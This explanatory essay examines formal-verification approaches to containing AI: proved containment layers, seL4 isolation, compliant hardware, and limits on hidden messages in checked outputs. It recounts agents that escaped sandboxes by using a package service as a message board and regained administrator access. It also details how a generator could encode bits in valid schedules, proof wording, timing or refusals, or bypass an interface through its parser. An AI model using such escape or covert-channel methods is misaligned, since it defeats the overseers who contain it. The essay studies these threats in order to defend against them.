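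By 7 October there had been little time for outside checking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes the claims as not independently verified, and OpenAI acknowledges that results without a Lean version could contain errors. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with the group's own comment, in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), that publication was the start of a process.

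Outsiders have had longer to examine an earlier result, OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. ETV Bharat links the 722 manuscripts to the model behind that claim. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the proof is technically correct, although its 166 pages are very hard to read.

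Anyone can rerun the checker on the manuscripts with Lean versions and compare the formal statements with the claims. Claims about the AI that produced the manuscripts are harder to test. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes work used a large swarm of agents. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. His doubt would remain even if all 722 manuscripts had flawless Lean proofs, because a proof file does not record how many agents worked on it.

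OpenAI has not given a specific reason for withholding the model. Free Press Journal reports only that the company is working to release it responsibly and has set no date. This suggests some concern about safety, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has seen the model misbehave.

### Which of these models are the same

The public accounts do not support the conclusion that the model behind the 722 manuscripts also attacked Hugging Face. Several of these models are easy to confuse because OpenAI kept them internal and trained them to work on hard problems for a long time.

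| Model | Role | Stated links |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, by METR's estimate; OpenAI stopped all its training and use on 25 July | None to the mathematical results |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 5% of the agents in the attack; a public model, run here without its cyber safeguards | None to the mathematical results |
| Long-horizon model | Disproved the unit distance conjecture; OpenAI paused and later restored its internal use | None to the Hugging Face attack |
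| Astra | Ten results with Lean proofs; released in September as GPT-6 Astra | Same family as a separate model that broke into OpenAI's own systems |
| Unnamed model | 722 manuscripts; unreleased | Same model as the Navier–Stokes claim, according to ETV Bharat |

The link in Astra's row concerns a different internal model. On 19 July, agents running on that model used material left over from the earlier break-in to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service. OpenAI states that it was a distinct model from the same family as Astra, with different later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

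The critics' argument does not depend on a closer connection. To show that the AI that wrote the 722 manuscripts had never left its sandbox, OpenAI would need records of its training and use, not the theorems.

### Narrow provers and general agents

Proponents can reply that a theorem prover need not be a general agent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that knows mostly mathematics and interacts only with a formal theorem prover. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* applies the same idea to building world models. It advises against fully automating this work, because that would expose people to the AI's mistakes and possible scheming. Instead, it proposes training narrow AI systems to assist human experts, who should ideally be able to audit the whole world model.

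Such a prover would pose much less of this risk. To attack Hugging Face, the agents needed a computer to run code on, a path to the internet, enough knowledge of the outside world to choose a target, and a place to exchange information. A single system that can only send proofs to a checker and receive a verdict would have none of these.

Practical provers are rarely so isolated, because they draw on libraries of earlier results and operators run many copies at once to speed up the search. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access either, but agents in them used a store of software packages as a message board. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access is insufficient when agents can reach and exploit shared services. A library of formal facts is also a shared service if many provers can read it and add to it, and agents could presumably use its lemmas to exchange messages in the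 same way. Even a narrow prover therefore needs limits on what its copies can pass to one another.

It is less clear whether a narrow prover would be good enough. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, two Google DeepMind systems for mathematics, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that it was a general-purpose language model with very little training specific to the competition. The comparison is rough because the problems were different each year.

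In 2026 the most prominent results have come from general models. OpenAI's unit distance result came from a general-purpose model, and its ten results in August came from a model it later sold for ordinary work. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced advances, and that Anthropic used an unreleased research version of its general model, Claude. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Muse Spark helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window.

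These are companies' announcements about their own products, and none reports a test against the best specialised prover. A narrow system might do as well as a general model on the more routine proofs that software verification requires. But anyone who now wants the strongest generator of proofs for hard theorems would probably choose a general model, which would know about much more than mathematics.

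A general model can still have narrow access. OpenAI's 2025 competition model worked without the internet, code or other tools, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes, and it wrote its proofs in ordinary language. If the account of the 722 manuscripts is right, one agent can also produce research results in a few hours without a swarm. Developers may therefore be able to remove much of the access that made the July attack possible without making their models much worse at mathematics.

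A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* describes research groups that teach language models to write Lean and give them access to a command line, so they can check each step as they write. One forum comment is only slight evidence that this is common, but the appeal is obvious, because a model that can test its own steps wastes less effort on proofs that fail. Groups that withheld this access would have to give up some convenience.

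Restricting the model's access while it searches for proofs also leaves the earlier stages unprotected. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said in 2025 that the competition model and the company's general agent came from the same reinforcement learning system, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A general model may train with tools and network connections, then write proofs without them. Any habit of probing its surroundings would have formed during training. The stored weights would also still be those of a general model, and anyone who copied them could run it with every tool restored.

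Until the output of this kind of AI is checked, safety depends on the barriers around the AI. Some researchers propose to prove properties of those barriers as well.

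## Proving properties of the container instead of the output

The usual barrier around an AI agent is a sandbox, which engineers test but generally don't prove correct. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, propose verifying the software through which an AI acts. They compare this software to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity if the operators lose active control. Just as the rods work even if the rest of the reactor malfunctions, the verified software would work even if the AI were misaligned.

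### An AI that may do anything

The model in an AI agent produces text, and ordinary software, which Moon and Varshney call the containment layer, turns the text into actions. The layer's developer fixes in advance which kinds of action it accepts. For the tank's generator, it might accept only reading a file and submitting a schedule with its certificate. If the model produces a request for anything else, the layer has no action to carry out.

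The proof treats the AI as a procedure whose code is unspecified. Whenever the software requests the next action, the verification tool allows for every possible answer of the right type, a technique known as "havoc". The developer has to prove that the software enforces its rules for all of these answers. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI was trained, what it wants or how capable it is, so the result holds even if the AI is hostile.

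The rules can refer only to the action, its arguments, the resulting event and the state of the software. They can therefore forbid unapproved network connections, the copying of model weights to outside servers, irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring. Moon and Varshney leave lying and manipulation to other methods, because these depend on what the AI's words mean.

### The theorem and its proof

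In the mathematical model, the containment layer is a machine that moves from state to state. The notation s –a/e→ s′ means that the AI's action a, in state s, can lead to the event e and the new state s′. The event is what reaches the outside world, or "no effect" if the layer refuses the action. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a condition that every step must meet.

The proof uses two such machines. The abstract model, M, is a simplified description of safe behaviour, and the implementation model, I, describes in more detail how the layer works. I "refines" M if there is a way to match their states and events that meets three conditions:

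- (R1) The starting states of M and I match.
- (R2) Suppose states m and s match, and I can take the step s –a/e→ s′. Then M can take a step m –a/d→ m′ with the same action, where m′ matches s′ and d matches e.
- (R3) Whenever a step of M meets its policy Π_M, the matching step of I meets its own policy Π_I.

In words, the theorem is that if M is safe whatever the AI does, and I refines M, then I is safe whatever the AI does. In symbols, suppose that I refines M and that, for every sequence of actions and every resulting run of M,

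Π_M(mₜ, aₜ, dₜ, mₜ₊₁) holds at every step t ≥ 0.

Then, for every AI and every resulting run of I,

Π_I(sₜ, aₜ, eₜ, sₜ₊₁) holds at every step t ≥ 0.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the layer around the tank's generator permits at most three file reads. M is a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one with each read and stops at 3. I keeps a list of the files it has opened and refuses to open more once the list has three entries. A counter value matches a list if it equals the list's length. At the start, 0 matches the empty list. When I opens a file, the counter and the list's length both go up by one, and when I refuses, neither changes, so they always match. The counter never exceeds 3, so the list never has more than three entries.

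The general proof follows the same pattern:

1. Take any run of I, with whatever actions the AI chose. By R1, the starting states match.
2. By R2, M can take a first step with the same action and arrive in a matching state. Repeating this for each later step builds a whole run of M with the same actions.
3. M is safe for every sequence of actions, so every step of this run meets Π_M.
4. By R3, every step of the original run meets Π_I.

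The argument is short, and most of the work is showing that a particular program satisfies its premises. Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to check both the premises and the theorem.

### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building AI agents, in which each action the AI chooses determines the next step in a graph. The verified interface has four kinds of action, and the policy has three rules: the agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, call only the tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny then compiled the verified program into Python. When they gave the Python program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. They report no test in which a capable AI tried to bypass the interface.

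The proved rule about files is that each path "starts with" the name of the workspace folder. If the test compares only characters, /work/../secret passes for a workspace called /work, although the two dots lead out of that folder. Unless other code resolved the path first, the agent could read a file outside its workspace even though the theorem is true.

Language models wrote much of the specification and proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 started from a template of safety properties and wrote the abstract model, the matching between the two machines and the proof. This creates a risk of empty specifications, because a model that can see the code could describe what the code does and call that the specification. The code would then meet the specification even if it were dangerous.

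To prevent this, the step that writes the safety property receives only a description of the interface and the template. The authors express the barrier as

MI(P; I | R, θ) = 0

where P is the property, I the implementation, R the permitted inputs and θ the language model's weights. Once R and θ are fixed, the code adds no information about P. But the formula takes the weights as given, and PocketFlow has been public since 2024, so the model may have seen its code during training.

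Each specification then has to pass three tests, or gates:

- The Dafny files must be well formed, which Dafny checks within a 30-second limit.
- Verification must fail when the pipeline replaces the proof with a nearly empty one. If it still succeeded, the specification would demand almost nothing.
- Verification must fail when a language model inserts a plausible error into the proof file.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. They ran it on each agent once with the barrier and once without. Every path through the two agents passed all the gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Runs without the barrier used 25% to 56% more tokens because the model also had to read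 the code.

The document agent exposed a weakness in the gates. Its safety depends on opening only approved documents, but the template had an entry only for tool calls, not for documents. With the barrier in place, the model treated each document as a tool call and required it to be on the approved list. Without the barrier, the model detected the mismatch and left the record of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded tool call is on the list was then true because no calls were recorded. This version also passed all three gates, although nothing in the specification restricted which documents the agent opened. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each safety rule applies to something that can happen.

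The gates are meant to catch mistakes, but a hostile model that helped write the specification could look for a gap of this kind, so people still need to read what an AI-written container guarantees. This is feasible for PocketFlow because its policy is so short. They would also have to read the matching between the two machines, which is part of the trusted base.

### Whether every effect passes through the interface

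The theorem covers events in the model. To apply it to a real system, Moon and Varshney assume that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the interface and appears in the model as an event, which they call effect exclusivity. This is a more precise version of the premise that a generator can affect the world only through checked outputs. Their proof replaces that premise within the interface, but they still have to assume that the agent cannot bypass the interface.

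Several possible ways round it lie outside the theorem:

- direct calls to Python or to code in other languages, and any file or network access that the environment provides by default
- faults in the Python runtime, the operating system or the sandbox
- hardware faults
- concurrency, timing and side channels, which are unintended signals such as how long a computation takes.

The parser, which turns the model's text into an action, is also unverified. It is trusted only to deliver an action of the right type. But it is an obvious target for a hostile model, which chooses every character the parser reads.

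The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. Moon and Varshney write, "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it," but the theorem adds almost no protection if the agent is allowed to run any command on a command line. An agent can even escape through an approved tool. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a package service that OpenAI had given them, and a rule that checked only the tool's name would have permitted their requests.

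Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the containment layer inside a sandbox. Common sandboxes rely on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and nobody has proved the kernel correct. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw disclosed in April 2026 that had been in the kernel for nearly a decade and let an ordinary process gain privileges it should not have.

### seL4 and verified isolation

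A sandbox could instead rest on a formally verified kernel. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, meaning it does only the work that cannot be left to less privileged programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. The proof took 11 person-years and about 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of code. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as large could take about a hundred times the work.

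The original paper, Klein (2009), assumed that the compiler was correct. For some versions of seL4, a separate tool now proves that the compiled program matches the C code. Other proofs show that a program running on seL4 cannot change data or obtain information without authorisation, or block other programs' access to resources. In 2026 the seL4 project announced that the company Proofcraft had completed these security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors.

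These properties suit a boxed generator well. If the generator's compartment had only one channel, leading to the checker, the generator could not reach any other program on the machine. People would still have to set up the compartments correctly, because the proofs apply only if isolated programs have no permission to write to each other's memory.

The proofs also have limits, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists in unusual detail. The main assumptions are:

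- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
- Devices that can access memory directly are either absent or well behaved.
- For secrecy, information leaks only through channels in the model. The model leaves out timing.

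An attacker can violate the assumption about hardware without physical access. Heiser mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same memory so often that nearby bits change, and writes that "all bets are off" if the hardware misbehaves.

Several of these assumptions fail, or are hard to check, on the machines that run large AI models. Such machines have many processor cores, while seL4's verification covers only one. They also depend on graphics processors (GPUs), which access memory directly. Special hardware can limit which memory a device reaches, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the verified versions accounts for this hardware. For now, seL4 would be more useful on a small gateway computer between the generator's server and the outside world. The gateway could run the containment layer and the checker, and its proofs would not depend on what happened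 inside the server. But the gateway would not stop copies of the generator on that server from communicating with one another.

The record since 2009 supports both the proofs and the warnings about their limits. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use, but small defects in every kind of unverified code. In July 2026, the release notes from seL4 (2026) described a flaw that let a program with enough permissions crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors. Every earlier version had the flaw, including verified ones, because the proof assumed that the cache code containing it was correct. A later release, 17.0.0, fixed further problems that the proofs did not cover, and the project thanked Anthropic for reporting several of them.

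AI may reduce the work needed to extend the verified part. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a project in which Claude wrote specifications and proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Rocq, a proof checker, confirmed that 239 functions through which other programs use these libraries will not crash under stated conditions. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. They cover only programs that do one thing at a time in a simplified model of Linux, and an operating system does much more than that. Anyone who used an AI to prove a container safe would also have to run that AI in some other container first.

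### Hardware that runs only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose provably compliant hardware, which would build the restriction into the chips. Secure hardware would check a "provable contract" before a device acted, and the contract could require digital signatures as well as proofs. Other contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

An attacker might respond by opening the device, so the chip would have sensors for changes in temperature, pressure, electric and magnetic fields, and acceleration. If the sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its cryptographic keys (zeroisation) or physically disable itself. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that someone who uses enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. An attacker could also trigger the self-destruction to put equipment out of service.

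Much of this still needs research. The paper's list of open problems includes a practical formal theory of compliant hardware and a proof that sensors would detect every physically possible attack. A physical device only approximates its mathematical description, so engineers would have to bound the error. They would also have to inspect the finished chip, because a proof about its design would not reveal a component that somebody added in the factory. In one known attack, a hidden capacitor charges whenever the chip carries out a certain rare instruction, and eventually opens a back door.

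Systems that control which code may run still have ordinary software faults. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that an AI code review found a flaw in Caliptra, a root of trust, the part of a chip that other parts rely on to confirm that their software is genuine. The flaw could have let Caliptra run unverified firmware, and its developers fixed it before Anthropic published the result. The same research found more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs called eBPF programs are safe to run inside the kernel. These flaws suggest that any system that decides which code may run needs to be proved correct itself, but they don't count against the method of checking a proof that comes with the code, because neither system works that way.

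A strict version of such a chip would also block the generator, because the generator is an unverified neural network. Combining the two proposals might avoid this, since the chip could require a proof about the containment layer and let any network run inside it. The proof would then cover the whole program, in the sense that only permitted actions could leave it.

### What a proved container changes

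For a generator that is running but has not yet produced a checked output, the risk has three parts:

p(running) ≤ p(forbidden action gets through) + p(bypass) + p(harm by permitted actions)

If the policy and the verification tool are correct, containment verification reduces the first term to almost nothing, which is an improvement over a proof about the output. The guarantee also applies during training, from the first practice task, because the theorem makes no assumptions about the network. But many practice tasks use a command line, which makes the interface too wide for the proof to be of much use.

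Moon and Varshney argue that a more capable AI cannot weaken their guarantee. That is true of the first term but probably false of the second, because a bypass depends on flaws in unproved software and hardware, and better models find more flaws. In tests described by Help Net Security, models looked for 21 known bugs in four open-source projects, using only the source code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some models may have memorised bugs from their training data, but on the nine bugs that no model recognised, the three models found zero, one and five respectively. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, so the trend doesn't have to favour attackers. But a container's safety record with today's AI is weak evidence about its safety with a stronger one.

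The third term depends on what people need from the generator. A theorem prover that can only look up earlier results and submit proofs needs a very narrow interface, and a proved container on a separate gateway would answer much of the critics' objection. The objection still mostly holds for a general agent with a command line and web access. Even the narrowest container has to let out the finished certificate, whose contents the generator chooses.

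## What an accepted output can still carry

The tank check leaves the generator many schedules to choose from. Suppose the generator sets the release to either 8 or 9 units in each of the eight hours. There are 2^8 = 256 such schedules. All of them are safe, because none releases less in any hour than the steady 8 units already proved safe, and the checker accepts whichever one the generator submits.

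A reader who knows the code can take each 8 as a 0 and each 9 as a 1. The schedule 8, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 then spells 01000001, which computers use for the letter A. Hiding a message in something that looks ordinary is called steganography. The reader might be a human accomplice, a copy of the generator on another machine, or a later model that trains on the plant's records. Even without a reader, the generator can use its choice between 8 and 9 to change how much water goes downstream. A schedule of eight 9s sends 8 more units than a schedule of eight 8s.

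### Counting the replies

Suppose a question has N valid outputs and the generator may also decline to answer. The reader then sees one of N + 1 possible replies. To tell M messages apart, the reader needs a different reply for each, so M cannot exceed N + 1. Since b bits distinguish 2^b messages, one answer carries at most

b ≤ log₂(N + 1)

For the 256 schedules, this is log₂ 257, or about 8.01 bits. The bound holds for every possible code because it depends only on the number of possible replies. T answers can form (N + 1)^T possible sequences, which carry at most T × log₂(N + 1) bits. At three schedules a day, the tank's generator could send almost 8,800 bits in a year, enough for one letter per schedule.

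The count has to include everything the reader can observe. If people can see to the nearest second when an answer arrives within an hour, the generator can also choose among 3,600 arrival times. That choice can add as much as 11.8 bits, which is more than the schedule itself carries. In his puzzle about the hostile genie, Christiano dealt with this by having the filter accept messages for ten minutes and always report after exactly ten minutes.

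The generator can also pass information through the text of the proof. In the earlier example with four conditions on x and y, the proof began by deriving that x is true. It could have begun with "x is false", "y is true" or "y is false" instead, since each follows from two of the conditions and contradicts the other two. Choosing among these four openings lets a two-line proof carry two bits. A long proof offers far more choices, and the generator can also add unnecessary steps. Operators can close this channel by having the checker discard the proof. But Dalrymple and colleagues' highest level of verification calls for proofs that people can read, which exposes readers to whatever the generator chose to put there.

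### A single permitted answer

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the objection about hidden messages by requiring the generator to prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution is. With only one correct solution, N is 1 and the bound falls to log₂ 2, or one bit, because the generator can only give the answer or decline.

The tank has many safe schedules, so the operators need a rule that picks one. They could ask for the lexicographically smallest safe schedule in whole numbers, which means ranking schedules like words in a dictionary. The schedule with the lower release in the first hour comes first, and the second hour breaks ties.

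With an inflow of up to 12 units an hour, a schedule is safe only if the total release after t hours is at least 12t − 40. For the eight hours this gives −28, −16, −4, 8, 20, 32, 44 and 56. The smallest schedule that keeps up is

0, 0, 0, 8, 12, 12, 12, 12

No schedule ranks lower than this one. A release cannot be less than zero, so the first three hours cannot be improved. A release of 7 in the fourth hour would let the level reach 101, as would a release of 11 in any later hour. Since only one schedule can come first in the ranking, the generator can only produce that schedule or decline.

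However, this schedule is worse than the one it replaces. In the worst case the tank is full after four hours and stays full for the other four, so a steady inflow of 12.1 units an hour, just outside the model, would make it overflow. The original schedule of 8 units an hour would have left room to spare. The rule that the operators used to remove the hidden message also removed most of the safety margin. If they think of it, they can restore a margin by lowering the limit in the specification to 90, which makes the answer 0, 0, 6, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12.

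Where a proof of uniqueness is too hard, the same defence suggests an upper bound on the entropy of the choice. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, on average, to somebody who doesn't know the message:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of output y. If all 256 schedules are equally likely, H is 8 bits. If the generator gives one standard schedule 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the others, H is about 0.16 bits.

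This does relax the requirement, but an average can hide a rare, informative reply. It is also unclear how people would learn an untrusted generator's output probabilities, since it could behave predictably until the one occasion that mattered. A dependable bound has to come from outside the generator, such as from a count of the valid outputs or a separate program that makes the final choice.

### Which outputs can be unique

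Some useful problems already have only one valid answer. A forum post titled *gatekeeper variation*, which credits the idea to Zvi Schreiber, proposes giving a boxed AI only problems in the class UP, where each "yes" answer has exactly one certificate that a computer can check efficiently. One such certificate is a number's prime factors listed in ascending order. The gatekeeper checks a proof that the problem belongs to the class, then passes the problem to the AI, and replies after exactly one hour.

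A commenter on the post objected that a general AI would be better than simpler software mainly at problems with some ambiguity. That seems broadly right. A problem often has one correct numerical answer but many designs that achieve it. The tank, for example, must release at least 56 units of water over eight hours, and many schedules release exactly 56. A specification for a sorting program can likewise fix the output for every input and still allow many ways to write the code. If a program has 300 places where either of two methods would work, those choices can carry 300 bits.

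Requiring the shortest correct program would, in principle, remove the generator's freedom to choose among correct programs. But the generator would have to prove that every shorter program fails, and some of those may run forever even though no proof of this exists. A more practical step is to convert the output to a standard form by renaming variables and sorting lists whose order is irrelevant. This removes choices that don't affect what the program does, but the generator can still choose between different methods.

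Christiano proposed a way to extract a whole proof through a filter that reports only "yes" or "no". The owner asks one genie whether it can find a proof of length 1, asks the next about length 2, and so on until a genie succeeds. Further genies then reveal the proof digit by digit, by answering whether some proof of that length begins with 0, then with 10, then with 101. The result should be the shortest proof, and the first in dictionary order among proofs of that length, so no genie chose it. The method needs about two questions per digit, though Christiano thought a cleverer version could extract a proof a trillion digits long in about 80 questions.

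He later added a note that the scheme does not work at all. A genie must prove a "yes", but its "no" has to be taken on trust. He had relied on punishment to keep the genies honest, but commenters argued that they might predict one another's behaviour and all withhold proofs until the search reached a proof that suited them. A proof of uniqueness avoids this weakness by showing that the other candidates fail, but it is much harder to supply. Nobody knows a general way to write short certificates that something does not exist, and most computer scientists think there is none.

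The cleverer version includes a step that is useful on its own, in which people add random conditions until only one solution is left. For the tank, a condition might be that the number of nines in hours 1, 4 and 5 is even. Each independent condition of this type halves the number of schedules left, so eight of them reduce the 256 schedules to one. That schedule is selected at random instead of by the generator, so it is a typical one, not one that fills the tank to the brim. Christiano warned that a typical solution can still be harmful. For example, almost every cure for cancer that meets the stated conditions might also kill the patients, and random selection would not prevent that.

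### Many short answers

Designers who cannot make an AI's output unique can still limit the number of possible outputs. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a low-bandwidth oracle, a question-answering AI that must choose its answer from a short list. The designers estimate how short a message could be and still be dangerous, and permit only shorter ones. Unlike a proof check, the list does not ensure that the answer is correct, but the oracle's reward depends on how well the answer turns out, so it has a reason to answer well.

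The restriction makes such oracles less useful. *Contest*, a forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask them, concedes that people can no longer ask whatever they like or have a long discussion to clarify terms. People could ask more questions to compensate, but a series of answers can be unsafe even if each one is safe.

In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. The designers ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If nobody can judge the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise using questions that split into parts, and checking and rewarding each part before asking for the next. They also want an oracle to maximize only the reward for its current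 answer, since one that plans ahead might give a series of replies that are each harmless alone but dangerous together.

Toby Ord proposed an oracle that answers only yes-or-no questions and is reset after every answer. Häggström (2018) examines this design in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*. A reset removes the oracle's memory but leaves its trained network unchanged. If a fresh copy could tell from a question its place in the series, it might work out which part of a message spread across the answers to send next.

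Even with proofs of uniqueness, the generator can send information by choosing when to decline, and the amount grows with use. At three schedules a day, it could send up to 1,095 bits a year, but it would have to decline about half the time, and the operators would notice. If they retire it after its tenth refusal, it can choose only which ten or fewer of the 1,095 occasions to refuse, which comes to about 79 bits. Limits on refusals are therefore worth having, although they would also penalise an honest generator that had met ten hard problems.

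Unrestricted outputs can carry much more hidden information. For example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. If the model had been free to make just 100 two-way choices of wording or method in each, it could have hidden about 72,000 bits, or 9,000 characters of text. There is no sign that it did, but a proof checker wouldn't have detected it.

### Using several generators

Inspecting an output for hidden messages cannot replace limiting them. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that an AI can hide messages that no inspector, however capable, could detect from the output. In other cases, removing the message necessarily changes the output's meaning. The paper's own method compares several models to limit hidden messages without having to detect them.

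The method takes k models, of which people believe at least s are safe without knowing which. It works in up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the models at random and take an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have given that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
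4. If no round has led to an acceptance, decline.

Suppose the tank has three models. Two are safe and choose evenly among the 256 schedules, while the third is hostile and always proposes the schedule that spells A. The models' probabilities of proposing that schedule are 1/256, 1/256 and 1, so the method accepts it only one time in 86 when it comes up. It accepts any other schedule three times in four. In a single round, the method outputs the letter A with probability 1/256, the same as a safe model alone.

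The procedure behaves as if the safe models had produced R outputs and the hostile models could only choose one of them or decline to answer. That leaves R + 1 possible replies, so one answer leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With one round, the limit is one bit, the same as for a proof of uniqueness, but the outputs don't have to be unique.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with an image model. One of three sources hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 pictures. Picking a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none over 30 prompts, and the share of prompts it declined fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The hostile source did not imitate the other two, which were the same model and so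 agreed perfectly.

Independent models agree much less, particularly on long outputs, where small differences in style accumulate until two models are unlikely to write the same text. The method then almost always returns no output. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work best on tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas, which are close to the kind of output that can be made unique anyway. The leakage also adds up over repeated calls. The guarantee depends on some of the generators being safe, which is a weaker assumption than trusting any particular one, but it still requires some trust in the AI.

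### Whether a few bits can do harm

Limiting how many bits an output can carry is useful only if it limits harm, and Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that it often doesn't. He starts from a problem the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a program whose owner may see only the bill. The program can leak some of the data to its owner by encoding it in the amount charged. Lampson suggested removing such channels where possible and otherwise reducing their capacity.

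Limiting how many bits an output can leak works well against an ordinary program, which does not select the most damaging data to leak. An AI with aims of its own could use a single bit to reveal the fact that matters most, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis. The sender and receiver do not need to use any bits to agree on which fact to send if the choice is obvious to both.

According to Schroeder de Witt, an argument from limited capacity to limited harm needs at least one of three further facts:

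- The sender does not choose strategically what to send.
- Sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful message.
- The channel is too small for even the most harmful message.

People cannot assume the first about an untrusted generator. The second is doubtful if the receiver is another copy of the same model, which would share all its habits and associations. The third depends on the kind of harm. A stolen card number takes 67 bits and a working design for a weapon would take many more, so a small enough channel cannot carry either in a single answer. But a signal to begin a plan that the parties already share takes only one bit, and any useful generator must be able to output at least that much.

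Consensus sampling likewise limits long messages but not very short ones. It keeps the probability of a harmful output to at most R times the average for the safest s models. An honest model would produce a particular m-bit message by chance with probability about 2^−m, so a hostile model can raise this to at most R × 2^−m. With R = 4 and the 67-bit card number, the bound is about 3 in 10^20. With a one-bit message, it is 4 × ½ = 2, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

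Schroeder de Witt's note is a conceptual argument, and he cites only preliminary evidence that today's AI agents can set up secure hidden channels by themselves. The one-bit case also needs someone outside who is waiting for the signal and can act on it. A generator that has never had a chance to arrange this can do little with one bit, but one that had already placed a copy of itself elsewhere before anyone checked an output could do much more. How much a small channel matters therefore depends partly on how well the container has worked. The theory is also unfinished, and *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still lists what models can hide in their outputs as an open question.

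If a channel is so small that it allows only two replies, people can work out in advance what would follow from each, whoever receives it. At the tank, they would check what happens if the expected schedule arrives and what happens if the generator declines to give one during a storm, when they need someone on duty who can set the valve by hand.

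## What people must still trust: specification, world model and checker

Even if the operators have contained the generator well and its schedule carries no hidden message, the tank can still overflow if the world model is wrong, and people can come to harm if the specification leaves them out. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for testing Python programs, made this objection to the 2024 framework in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He told its proponents that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because they now have to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time asking directly which harms worry them and how each might happen.

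Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels. A property is something that should always or never be true, such as "nobody drowns". A specification describes what a system does, an implementation carries it out, and reality is what people care about. A proof shows that the implementation meets the specification. Someone still has to judge whether the specification ensures the property and whether the implementation behaves in reality as the proof assumes.

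Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection about models, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers. He argues that any guarantee will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit would not stop the computer.

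### A storm, and the land below the tank

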